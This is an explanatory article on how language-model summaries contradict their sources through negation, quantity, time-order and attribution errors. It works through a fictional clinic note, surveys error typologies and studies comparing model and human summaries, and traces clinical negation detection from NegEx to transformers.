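# How language model summaries misstate negation, quantities, time order and attribution

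## What it means for a summary to contradict its source

Automatic text summarization uses software to produce a shorter version of a document that keeps what its reader needs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work, including condensing medical notes, meeting transcripts, testimony and reports. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names tools from the software company Epic, Stanford and Penn Medicine that summarize patient records for clinicians at work. Readers of such summaries often have no time to open the source record, which is the document or transcript that the model condensed, so if the summary contradicts the record, they act on the error.

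Four kinds of contradiction matter most in records of what people said and did. A summary can omit or reverse a denial, give a wrong number or attach a number to the wrong thing, change the order of events, or attribute one person's words or details to someone else.

How a summary is produced affects how easily such errors enter. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the source, from abstractive ones, which software writes in new wording. Hybrid systems extract key material first and then rewrite it. A language model asked for a summary normally writes an abstractive one, in which each word is a probable continuation of the source and of the words already written. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) points out that training for probable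 wording does not necessarily reward agreement with the source.

Copying text from the source is safer, but it can still mislead. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 extractive summaries of news articles, and 30% had at least one misleading feature. One summary joined a fragment about the deaths of more than 200 climbers to another about clearing trash from Mount Everest, as if the cleaning had killed them. Most cases were milder, typically a pronoun without the noun it referred to. References pointed to the wrong thing in 3.9% of the summaries, and 1.1% had false links between sentences.

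### A worked record

The following clinic note is fictional.

> Mrs. Hale, 68, attended with her daughter. She took lisinopril until March, when Dr. Osei stopped it because of a dry cough and started amlodipine. In April she began to feel dizzy on standing. She denies chest pain and has not fainted. Her daughter says that Mrs. Hale often forgets her tablets; Mrs. Hale disagrees. Current medications: amlodipine 10 mg and atorvastatin 40 mg, each once daily. Blood pressure was 118/70 sitting and 96/60 standing. Plan: blood tests this week, then a review of the amlodipine dose in two weeks. Mrs. Hale will keep a diary of the dizzy spells.

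A fluent summary of it might run as follows. Italics mark the wrong words, and the class of error stands in parentheses.

> Mrs. Hale, 68, attended with her daughter and has dizziness on standing and *chest pain* (negation error). Dr. Osei replaced lisinopril with amlodipine *after the dizziness began* (temporal error). Mrs. Hale takes *amlodipine 40 mg and atorvastatin 10 mg* (quantity error), each once daily, but *she reports* (attribution error) that she often forgets her tablets. She will have blood tests this week and a review of the amlodipine dose in two weeks.

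In the record, the word "denies" is a negation cue and "chest pain" is its scope, the text that the cue negates. The summary keeps the scope but omits the cue. The temporal error changes what a doctor would suspect. Mrs. Hale became dizzy after she started amlodipine, so the drug is a possible cause, but the summary puts the dizziness first. In the quantity error, both drugs and both figures appear in the record but are paired wrongly in the summary, so searching the record for any one of them would not reveal the error.

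The attribution error turns the daughter's disputed claim into an admission by the patient. A related error drops the speaker and states the claim as fact ("Mrs. Hale often forgets her tablets"). Commercial products make mistakes of this sort. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, documented a physical examination in their notes of telephone calls. The scribes had rewritten the patient's history as a clinician's findings.

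A pharmacist might question a 40 mg dose of amlodipine. Otherwise the summary reads well, and a reader without the record has little reason to doubt it.

### Faithfulness, truth and omission

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source record, whether or not the record is true. Suppose Mrs. Hale did have chest pain and hid it from Dr. Osei. It would still be faithful to write that she denies chest pain, and the summary above would be unfaithful even though it happened to be correct.

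Maynez and colleagues give a real example of a statement that is true but unfaithful to its source. A news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London did not mention the year of the election, and a model correctly added "2016". They argue that such additions are acceptable if they are accurate and improve the summary. But in their own results, when systems of that period wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, more than 90% of the added material was wrong. The argument is even weaker for a clinic note or a witness statement, because a model cannot infer from general knowledge what a patient or witness said on a particular day.

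*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that some researchers use "factuality" to mean agreement with the world, while others use it to mean agreement with the source. Many papers that count "factual errors" are therefore counting failures of faithfulness, which are disagreements with the source.

Ji and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If the summary had added that Mrs. Hale lives alone, that error would be extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues classify errors by origin, so an intrinsic error misuses material from the document and an extrinsic one brings in material from elsewhere. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ on numbers. If the summary had given the amlodipine dose as 20 mg, a figure found nowhere in the record, the error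 would be intrinsic under the first definition because it contradicts the record, and extrinsic under the second because the figure came from outside. Contradiction is the more useful test for checking records, since it identifies the statements that a checker can disprove from the record. By that test, all four errors in the worked summary are intrinsic.

The summary also leaves out the blood pressure readings, although a fall from 118 to 96 on standing bears directly on why Mrs. Hale is dizzy. This fault is an omission, which means that the reader needed the content and did not get it. Marking the summary's words cannot show an omission because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, an omission leaves no words to verify.

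Identifying an omission also requires judging importance. Lin and colleagues count a sentence of the record as omitted if it is salient and the summary does not cover it. They measure salience as the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content, given the whole record. Fox and colleagues count any information established in the consultation but missing from the note, and grade severity separately. The missing symptom diary would be a minor omission for Fox's group and probably not an omission for Lin's.

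A summary can also contradict its source by leaving words out. Dropping "denies" is enough to cause the negation error above. If a summary kept the daughter's complaint but dropped "Mrs. Hale disagrees", every remaining word would come from the record, yet the reader would think nobody disputed the complaint.

### Typologies of error

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted errors by the level of language at which they arise. Crowd workers applied the scheme to 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles, with three workers labeling each sentence.

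The lowest level is the semantic frame, an outline of one event or state. It has a predicate (what happened), participants (who or what took part) and circumstances such as time and place. Pagnoni's group illustrate the categories with an article on the 2019 approval of the first Ebola vaccine. Writing that the regulator rejected the vaccine is a predicate error, writing that it approved a COVID-19 vaccine is an entity error, and dating the approval to 2014 is a circumstance error.

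Discourse errors are errors in how statements connect. A coreference error is a pronoun or similar expression that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. A discourse link error misstates how statements are related, for example by saying that clinical trials came before the virus was sequenced when they came after. The last level, content verifiability, covers statements that are absent from the article and sentences too ungrammatical to check.

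| Error in the worked summary | FRANK level | FRANK category | Variants that belong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: denied chest pain becomes present | Semantic frame | Predicate | |
| Quantity: the two doses change places | Semantic frame | Entity (wrong attribute) | A wrong date is a circumstance error |
| Temporal: the drug switch follows the dizziness | Discourse | Discourse link | A wrong month for the switch is a circumstance error |
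| Attribution: the patient makes the daughter's claim | Semantic frame | Entity (wrong participant) | An ambiguous "she" is a coreference error |

FRANK has no category called negation, number or attribution. Pagnoni and colleagues treated negation as a predicate error when they inserted altered sentences to test their annotators. Where the other classes belong follows from the category definitions. FRANK's counts can't be used as counts of the four classes, because a predicate error may be a missing "not" or a wrong verb.

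Discourse link errors made up 3% of the breakdown of faulty summaries, against 36% for entity errors. This low share also needs careful interpretation, because 1,000 of the 2,250 summaries were a single sentence long, and Pagnoni's group note that such summaries contain no discourse errors.

In *Truth or Error?*, Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020) gave each faulty sentence two labels. The first describes how the system produced the sentence: it dropped necessary words, combined pieces of the source wrongly, fabricated something, or copied text that needed rewriting. The second describes the effect on the reader, and is "malformed" if the sentence is hard to read or "misleading" if it leaves the reader with a false belief. All four errors in the worked summary are misleading. The lost "denies" is a case of dropped words, and the exchanged doses are a wrong combination.

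Lux's group applied the labels to 800 news summaries from four systems. The two systems built on pretrained language models wrote fewer malformed sentences than the other two, 7% and 8% compared with 11% and 16%. They did no better on misleading sentences, with 8% and 11% compared with 4% and 8%. Sentences that departed further from the source's wording were more than twice as likely to mislead. The systems are long obsolete, and their rates don't indicate how current models perform, but the comparison shows that fluency and faithfulness can improve separately.

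### Why error rates rarely compare across studies

Published figures on how often summaries get negation wrong may be hard to pool because annotation schemes differ. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, faced a similar problem when they merged nine annotated collections into a benchmark called AggreFact. Some of the collections had only a yes-or-no label, one had a five-point scale, and others had lists of error types. Annotators judged units ranging from a single word to the whole summary.

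Their survey of the literature lists 16 types of error. Four papers use a "negation" type, four use "number", two use "temporal" and one uses "quantity", which is listed separately from "number". Only one paper uses the negation, number and temporal types together. No type covers words credited to the wrong speaker (the "attribute error" on the list concerns properties of things). FRANK is listed under none of the three, although its categories can cover all of these mistakes. A swapped dose could therefore count towards the number-error rate in one study and the entity-error rate in another.

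Converting error labels from one scheme to another introduces further distortions. Tang and colleagues reduced the error types to intrinsic and extrinsic errors in noun phrases and predicates, and left out discourse errors because they were uncommon. They classed FRANK's predicate and entity errors as extrinsic. The negation, quantity and attribution errors in the worked summary would therefore all count as additions from outside the source, though each contradicts the record. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their FRANK mapping was the least accurate of their four, and that an entity error can be either intrinsic or extrinsic.

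Researchers who share a scheme sometimes classify the same error differently. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) adopts FRANK's categories without the grammatical one and treats a forecast restated as fact as a predicate error, whereas FRANK's original definition lists modality, the marking of something as possible or certain, among the circumstances. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) adapts FRANK for intelligence analysts, drops the discourse level and counts mismatches between time periods as semantic errors. Schemes for conversations add further types, such as the missed turn in *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026).

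Annotators also disagree. When all three of FRANK's annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the type of error was only 0.39 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the study by Lux and colleagues, most disagreements were about whether a sentence contained an error at all. One article described a childcare company as nationally acclaimed, but the summary applied the description to an employee named Schwab, and two of the three annotators missed the error. When Tang and colleagues removed duplicates from their benchmark, they found 100 summaries that one collection labeled faithful and another labeled unfaithful.

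A difference between two models within one study, using the same scheme and annotators, is better evidence than a difference between results from two papers. A published rate for "negation errors" needs to come with a definition of the term and the number of denials that the summaries could have got wrong.

### How researchers check faithfulness

Researchers use four main methods, none of them reliable for every type of error:

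- Human annotators read the summary against the source and mark what does not agree.
- Entailment models, which are classifiers trained to decide whether one text follows from another, test each piece of the summary against the source.
- Question-answering methods generate questions from the summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers.
- LLM judges are language models that receive the source and the summary with an instruction to flag problems or decide whether the summary is faithful.

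## Three views of how serious these errors still are

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains. Some think strong models have nearly eliminated it and now make fewer of these mistakes than people do. Others think particular distortions persist in summaries that read well. A third group, mainly people who evaluate medical summaries, worries less about misstatements than about what a summary leaves out or adds.

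### Strong models have nearly removed the problem

Optimists argue that because human writers also make mistakes, a model's summary should be judged in practice by whether it contains more errors than the one a person would have written instead. In 2023, two groups of researchers found that model summaries contained fewer errors than human ones.

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, compared summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with summaries by people and by smaller models trained for each task. The five tasks covered single news articles, sets of articles, dialogue, computer code, and English articles summarized in Chinese. Each task had 50 documents, all newer than the models' training data. Two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs, and on every task they preferred the GPT models' summaries to those by people and by the smaller models. Annotators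 then marked hallucinations, meaning content that the source does not support, and found 43 in GPT-4's summaries and 151 in the human ones. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary, and they expected later models to do even better.

Those totals mix contradictions of the source with additions to it. Pu and colleagues also reported what share of the hallucinations were additions, so it is possible to work out the rest:

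| Task | GPT-4: all hallucinations | GPT-4: contradictions | Human: all hallucinations | Human: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Sets of news articles | 5 | 3 | 62 | 17 |
| English to Chinese | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Code | 9 | 6 | 46 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 26 | 151 | 44 |

GPT-4's lead over the human writers shrinks from 108 errors to 18 when only contradictions count, and 14 of the 18 come from the sets of news articles. On three of the five tasks, the two sides are within one error of each other. Most of the human writers' extra errors were added material, some of which may have been true. The human summaries were also an inconsistent baseline. The Chinese ones, for instance, were machine translations of English summaries that a student had corrected.

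The stronger evidence for people who work with records came from medicine. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) tried eight models and chose GPT-4, with examples of similar documents and their summaries in its prompt. Ten physicians compared its summaries with those of medical experts, without knowing which was which, for 100 each of radiology reports, patients' questions and progress notes from intensive care. They rated the two summaries equivalent in 45% of cases, preferred the model's in 36% and preferred the expert's in 19%.

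Van Veen and colleagues also sorted fabricated information into three types. The model misread an ambiguous passage in 6% of samples, changed an existing fact in 2% and invented something in 5%. The rates for the experts were 9%, 4% and 12%. In one radiology report, an expert confused left and right but the model did not. Physicians rated the experts' summaries as riskier, in the likelihood of harm (14% against 12%) and in its extent (22% against 16%).

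The 2% rate for changed facts, the closest match to contradictions of the record, is low, but the summaries were very short. The model's summaries averaged 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) for radiology reports, 29 for progress notes and 15 for patients' questions. The progress note summaries were lists of three to seven medical problems, which left almost no room for errors in time order or attribution. Van Veen and colleagues left doctor-patient dialogue out of the physicians' comparison because the transcripts were too long to read.

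In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) began by questioning Van Veen's claim and reviewed 30 studies. Of these, 17 summarized radiology reports, 15 used intensive care data, and only six analyzed how the models failed. The reviewers named the order of events across long records as a remaining obstacle.

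The models in both 2023 studies are now several generations old. Later work on whole hospital stays partly supports the optimists. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarize 292 stays at a Dutch hospital, with no editing by physicians. Clinicians who did not know who had written each summary rated the model's as no less correct than the physicians', and the total scores did not differ. Yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. Missing content may explain some of that gap, since the model scored lower on completeness. The median correctness score was also 5 out of 5 for both groups, and a median can stay at the maximum while a minority of summaries contain serious errors.

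There is less evidence on newer models. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with specialists in knee rehabilitation. Reviewers' ratings did not differ significantly, but the study used only two source documents, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

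Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, offer a reason to expect further improvement. Resident physicians edited model-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays, changing 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, and judged the model's to contain more false statements in 26% of comparisons and the physicians' in 9.5%. They attributed many of these faults to awkward language and to events in the wrong sequence. Small and colleagues trace the sequencing errors to a workaround. The older GPT models could not read a whole record at once, so the software summarized each note and then summarized the summaries. Newer models can read far more text and do not need that step, so if this explanation is right, the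 sequencing errors it caused should disappear.

### Distortions persist under fluent prose

Readers notice fluency more easily than a misplaced figure, so when asked to pick the better of two summaries, they can easily choose the one that reads better. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argue that studies like Pu's favored models partly for this reason. A single overall preference mixes fluency with content, so good prose can make up for thin or faulty information.

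Liu and colleagues therefore had people rate informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately, on five-point scales, and then rank the summaries overall. The machine summaries came from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The five datasets covered Chinese web novels, research papers, sets of news articles, recorded scientific talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 samples, three crowd workers read one human summary and five machine summaries in random order, with no sign of who had written them.

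The raters ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Human writers scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. As the argument predicts, the models wrote more smoothly but conveyed the source less well.

Further tests supported the result. The models might have seen the published human summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues commissioned 120 new ones, and the human lead on faithfulness grew on every dataset. Better prompting helped only a little. Human writers won 68% of comparisons on faithfulness under the standard prompt, 65% when the models first listed the main claims and 64% when they corrected their own drafts. The length of the source had a larger effect. When language models judged summaries of research papers, the human lead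 on faithfulness rose from 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers to 0.57 for the longest. This is worrying for anyone who summarizes medical files or hearing transcripts, which are often long.

However, the study's central argument has a weak point. The win rates of 66% to 90% come from overall rankings, the kind of judgment that Liu and colleagues criticize. If fluency distorted such rankings, the models' summaries should have ranked higher, but the human ones did. Raters may have paid more attention to content because they rated the four qualities first. The human summaries may also have been better than the ones Pu used. The explanation of Pu's result is therefore plausible but unproven.

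The study's main fact check also accepts evidence from the web, so it measures truth as well as agreement with the source. When Liu and colleagues restricted the check to the source, human writers scored about 0.06 higher than the average model on four datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. On research papers, all five models scored higher than the human writers because the humans had added background that the papers did not contain. The restricted check is the relevant one for records, and the human lead is smaller and less consistent there than on the main check. Its scores still do not separate contradictions from additions. The datasets include no clinical notes or conversations, where denials and competing speakers are common.

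Liu and colleagues give examples of particular distortions but no error rates for them. They asked each model to write an abstract of their paper without changing the precision or meaning of any quantity, and they marked eight errors in the five abstracts. Claude's abstract listed eight linguistic measures, but the paper has seven. GPT's named the wrong model as the closest to the human writers. Qwen's gave a range of 0.08 to 0.13 for one fact-checking method, but the paper gives only a combined range of 0.04 to 0.13 for all four methods.

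At least one of the eight is debatable. Gemini's abstract said that when models judge their own work, their scores rise mainly on informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues marked this as a reversal and gave coherence and conciseness as the right answer. In their own figures, however, faithfulness changes most, by 0.14 points on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 on the other three scales.

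A medical case shows why such errors are easy to miss. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) describes a machine summary of a simulated patient record that said a decision to increase diabetes medication was "due to worsening control". In the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worse. The summary was right about the increase and gave a common reason for it, so a reader could only find the error by checking the record.

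Liu and colleagues also write that existing checks catch coarse errors such as swapped names and reversed negations, but that shifts in quantity, reversed causes and reordered events "remain difficult to detect reliably". They cite earlier work for this claim and did not measure it themselves.

### Omissions and additions matter more

People who hold the remaining view can accept most of these findings, but they object that counting misstatements leaves out the larger danger, omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) reports 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on summaries produced inside a health record system. The comments were mostly favorable. Where the physicians found inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information, and the study concludes that omissions "may represent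 a larger threat" than hallucinations. Lin and colleagues call omissions the most common failure in summaries of patient records.

Part of the argument is about which errors a reader can notice. A pharmacist may doubt a wrong dose and look it up, but if the summary leaves out an allergy, nothing prompts them to check.

A model's faithfulness score can improve while its summaries become less useful, because the model can avoid misstatements by leaving out difficult material. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) reports a result that fits this concern. In ward-round records, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated no more than physicians did but omitted about twice as much.

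Developers may not see the omissions either. Fox and colleagues published the instructions for an LLM judge that they use in production, in which they tell the judge not to count information missing from a note as an error and not to flag it. This rule makes sense for judging faithfulness, but a team that relied on this judge alone would learn nothing about what its notes left out.

Invented details are also hard to reject, because a reader has to check the whole record to confirm that they appear nowhere in it. In Van Veen's study, the model invented information more often than it altered existing facts.

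The weakness of this view is that a less frequent error can do more harm. The chart-review study's own example of a danger to patients is a misstatement, in which a summary called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, "severe" when it was "moderate". A doctor may still ask about a missing fact, but reading "severe" gives them a reason to act. Omissions and misstatements also overlap, as the dropped "denies" in Mrs. Hale's summary shows.

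### Where the views part

The three camps differ first on how common each class of error is, and none of the studies above can settle that. Pu's and Van Veen's groups distinguished altered from invented information, and Liu's group relied mostly on ratings and overall scores. None of them counted negation, quantity, temporal and attribution errors separately. A low overall rate can hide a high rate for one class if the documents contained few places where the model could make that error. It would help to know the error rate per opportunity, which is the number of errors of one class divided by the number of places where they could have occurred.

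They also disagree about whether stronger models make fewer of these errors. Pu and colleagues expected steady improvement, and Small's account of the sequencing errors gives one way this could happen. Liu and colleagues found that people still outperformed models available in spring 2026, but they tested no older models, so their results do not show whether the gap is closing.

Deciding whether omissions are a more serious problem than misstatements requires judging how much harm each does, as well as counting them. The number of omissions counted also depends on what each research group thinks a reader needs.

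The last disagreement, over whether current checks can detect these errors, affects how far the other evidence can be trusted. If automatic checks miss reordered events, a study that relies on them will find few such errors and will seem to support the optimists. Human readers can also misjudge summaries. One physician in Van Veen's study noticed that a summary had invented a urinary tract infection and assumed the model had written it, when a medical expert had.

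## How clinical software learned to recognise denied findings

Doctors diagnose partly by exclusion, so clinical notes are full of denials. A doctor who suspects a heart attack asks about chest pain and breathlessness and writes down the answers even when they are no. Radiologists list what a scan does not show, to reassure the doctor who ordered it. In *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (2001), Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues ran a simple program over 42,160 reports that physicians in Pittsburgh had dictated in one month. It marked between 39% and 83% of clinical observations as absent, depending on the type of report. Chest pain was absent in 85% of its mentions, and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in 98%.

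Hospitals wanted to search these notes long before software could summarize them. Search engines of the time usually skipped "no" and "not" as too common to index, so a search of the Pittsburgh reports for "pneumothorax" would have returned mostly patients who did not have one. Elkin, Brown and colleagues (2005) warn in *A controlled trial of automated classification of negation from clinical notes* that missing a "no" can lead to unnecessary tests, and that wrongly marking an allergy as denied can hide it.

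### NegEx: cues and a limited scope

Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, introduced NegEx, a program that decides whether a sentence denies a finding. Other software first marks the findings and diseases by matching them against a standard medical vocabulary, and strips out the punctuation. NegEx then applies 35 phrases in three lists:

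1. It sets aside false cues, which contain a negating word but do not deny a finding. Examples are "gram negative" (a type of bacterium) and "not certain if". Later versions added "no increase", since a patient with no increase in swelling still has swelling.
2. It searches for cues that come before a finding, such as "no", "denies" and "without", and labels the finding absent if at most five words stand between the two.
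3. It does the same in the other direction for cues that follow a finding, such as "unlikely".

In the sentence "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", the cue is "no". Cyanosis (bluish skin) directly follows "no", and edema (swelling) comes three words later, after "cyanosis, clubbing, or". Both findings are within NegEx's distance limit, so NegEx correctly labels them absent.

In "no cyanosis and positive edema", only three words separate "no" from "edema", so NegEx labels the edema absent although the patient has it. NegEx counts words and does not recognise that "positive" begins a new claim. Its word limit can also be too short. In "no signs or symptoms of reoccurrence of his GI bleeding", "bleeding" is too far from "no", so NegEx misses the denial.

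NegEx handled the word "not" particularly badly, and was right in only 58% of the cases where it relied on that word. It would mark the infection as absent in "This is not the source of the infection". Chapman and colleagues also compare "We did not treat the infection" with "We did not detect an infection". The two sentences have much the same structure, and a reader can tell which patient is infected only from the meaning of the verb.

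Three physicians provided the correct answers for 1,000 sentences from intensive care discharge summaries. On the 500 sentences that contained one of its negation phrases, 84.5% of the findings NegEx labeled absent really were absent (its precision), and it caught 82.4% of all absent findings (its recall). An older program, which negated everything from the negation phrase to the end of the sentence, had a higher recall of 88.3% but a precision of only 68.4%. Limiting how far the negation extended made NegEx miss some denials but prevented many more false ones.

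### ConText: the same method for people and time

Even a finding that is not denied may not be the patient's current problem. It may be a relative's condition, part of the patient's history, or mentioned only in a warning about what might happen. In *ConText*, Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) noticed that clinicians signal these cases much as they signal negation, with a cue and its scope, so they extended NegEx to three properties of each condition.

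By default, ConText labels every condition as affirmed, recent and belonging to the patient. It then goes to each cue, skips it if it is part of a false cue, and otherwise extends the cue's scope to the end of the sentence unless a stop word comes first. It changes the label of every condition inside that scope. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", the word "but" ends the scope of "denies", so the dizziness stays affirmed. In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", the scope of "mother" ends at "patient", so ConText assigns the heart failure to the mother and the chest pain to the patient.

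The test used 1,620 mentions of 55 conditions in 90 emergency department reports:

| Label | Example of a cue | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | "denies" | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Historical | "history" | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| Hypothetical | "if" | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| Someone else's | "mother" | 50.0% | 100% |

ConText's negation scores are well above those of NegEx, but its task was easier. It had to handle only 55 conditions, and other software had already interpreted words such as "afebrile" (without fever). One physician provided the correct answers and revised some of them after seeing where the software's answers differed. The last row is based on only eight cases.

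Time was harder because "history" can refer to years or to a few days, and ConText's patterns expected digits, so they missed "the last couple of weeks". The label "historical" meant only that a condition began at least 14 days before the visit, so it could not show whether Mrs. Hale's dizziness came before or after her change of drug. ConText also recorded who had a condition but not who reported it, so it could not distinguish the daughter's claim about the tablets from an admission by Mrs. Hale.

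### Six assertion classes

In 2010 a research competition, the i2b2/VA challenge, gave developers a shared set of six labels, called assertion classes. Systems had to assign one to each medical problem in a note. *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011) reports how common each class was among the 18,550 test cases and how well the winning system did. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are low if either is low. The examples are illustrative.

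| Class | Example | Share of test cases | Winner's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "She has pneumonia" | 70.2% | 95.9 |
| Absent | "No fever" | 19.5% | 94.2 |
| Possible | "This may be pneumonia" | 4.8% | 64.3 |
| Hypothetical | "Return if fever develops" | 3.9% | 88.4 |
| Conditional | "Penicillin causes a rash" | 0.9% | 26.3 |
| Not associated with the patient | "Her father had a stroke" | 0.8% | 82.4 |

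The winner's overall score was 93.6, but present and absent problems made up nearly 90% of the cases, so weak results on possible and conditional problems hardly affected it. Kim's entry labeled most conditional problems as present. The challenge's guidelines treated allergies as conditional, so this mistake can make a reaction that occurs only after a patient takes a drug look like a current illness. After the competition, Kim and colleagues redesigned their system for the rare classes, but it still found only 30% of the conditional cases.

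### Why good scores did not transfer

Many developers came to believe that software could detect negation reliably because published scores were above 90%. In *Negation's Not Solved* (2014), Wu, Miller and colleagues tested that belief by moving two systems between four collections of text. One was a version of NegEx with its rules unchanged. The other was a classifier that learned from labeled examples, using the words around a finding, a list of cues and the grammar of the sentence. The table gives F1 scores for each collection, with the classifier's scores in the last two columns.

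| Tested on | Contents | NegEx rules | Trained on one other collection | Trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Radiology and breast cancer notes | 62.3 | 58.6 to 74.7 | 93.5 |
| i2b2 2010 | Discharge summaries and progress notes | 82.1 | 80.7 to 82.6 | 93.6 |
| MiPACQ | Clinical notes, doctors' questions and online medical articles | 71.3 | 61.2 to 71.9 | 73.6 |
| NegEx Test Set | Six types of report from Pittsburgh | 95.3 | 59.3 to 95.4 | Not available |

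NegEx did very well on text from Pittsburgh, where its developers worked, and much worse elsewhere. The classifier also did worse on unfamiliar text, and more training data did not solve the problem. When it was trained on i2b2 notes, its scores on the SHARP and MiPACQ collections stopped improving after about a fifth of the data. Training on the other three collections raised the SHARP score to 79.0 but gave only 69.9 on the NegEx Test Set.

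Wu and colleagues concluded that negation detection is easy to optimize for one collection of clinical text but hard to generalize to others. A hospital can get good results if it adapts the rules or labels some of its own notes, but it cannot rely on a score measured elsewhere.

Some of the drop may come from differences in labelling. The i2b2 annotators counted "afebrile" as a denied problem, but the annotators of the other collections did not, because the word has no separate negating cue. Wu's group examined such differences, along with the length and type of the findings, and none fully explained the results. The SHARP figures are also uncertain because the SHARP test set had only 48 negated items. But the i2b2 test set had 3,609, and the classifier still gained 11 points on it from training on the same collection.

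Negation cues can fail in new text, such as text in another language. In *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, Skeppstedt (2011) translated the NegEx phrases into Swedish and found almost the same recall as in English, but precision fell from 84.5% to 75.2%. One cause was *icke* ("non-" or "not"), which often begins the name of a disease that the patient does have, such as non-allergic asthma. Another was *utan*, which can mean "without" or "but".

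### Transformers and large models as teachers

Most later systems use transformers, neural networks that interpret each word in light of the words around it. *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports* (Su, Babore and Kahn, 2024) compared a transformer called CAN-BERT with medspaCy, a rule-based system, on 984 reports from an American health system. Neither had been adapted to that health system's reports. Medical students labeled 2,800 terms from the reports by hand, of which 387 were negated.

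| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| medspaCy (rules) | 0.356 | 0.795 | 0.492 |
| CAN-BERT (transformer) | 0.768 | 0.785 | 0.777 |

The transformer wrongly marked far fewer findings as negated than the rules did, 94 compared with 569, but it did not find more denials. The definition of negation may account for part of the difference in errors, since the annotators counted "No clear pneumothorax" as not negated, and a rule triggered by "no" would tend to mark it as negated. Su and colleagues also set CAN-BERT's decision threshold at the best point on its performance curve, which was not possible with the rules. Even so, its F1 of 0.777 is far below the scores above 0.9 that systems reached on the i2b2 notes, as Wu's findings would lead us to expect.

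The usual remedy is to train on local reports, but experts have to label them first. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models could act as "teachers" by labeling the reports used to train smaller transformers. They used 6,000 radiology reports from three branches of one hospital in Taiwan and scored each system on 12 keywords that trigger alerts there, such as "fracture" and "tumor".

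Small transformers trained on 4,200 expert-labeled reports reached F1 scores of 0.982 to 0.985 at their best. Those trained on the large models' labels scored 0.924 to 0.972. When the large models did the task directly, with ten labeled examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974, Gemma 4 0.957 and Qwen3.6-Plus 0.950. Although GPT-5.3 Chat scored highest, transformers trained on its labels were no better than those trained on labels from the other two.

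BERT, a small transformer, found 96.8% of terse denials such as "(–) Metastasis" after training on expert labels but only 66.1% after training on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat.

These scores do not overturn Wu's conclusion, because the training and test reports came from the same hospital and the test covered only 12 keywords. Weng and colleagues also grouped denials with some uncertain statements, since neither should set off an alert. The result for GPT-5.3 Chat suggests that a hospital may now need far fewer labeled reports. After the researchers refined its prompt on about 80 local reports, it scored within about 0.01 of transformers trained on thousands.

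### From labeling a finding to restating it

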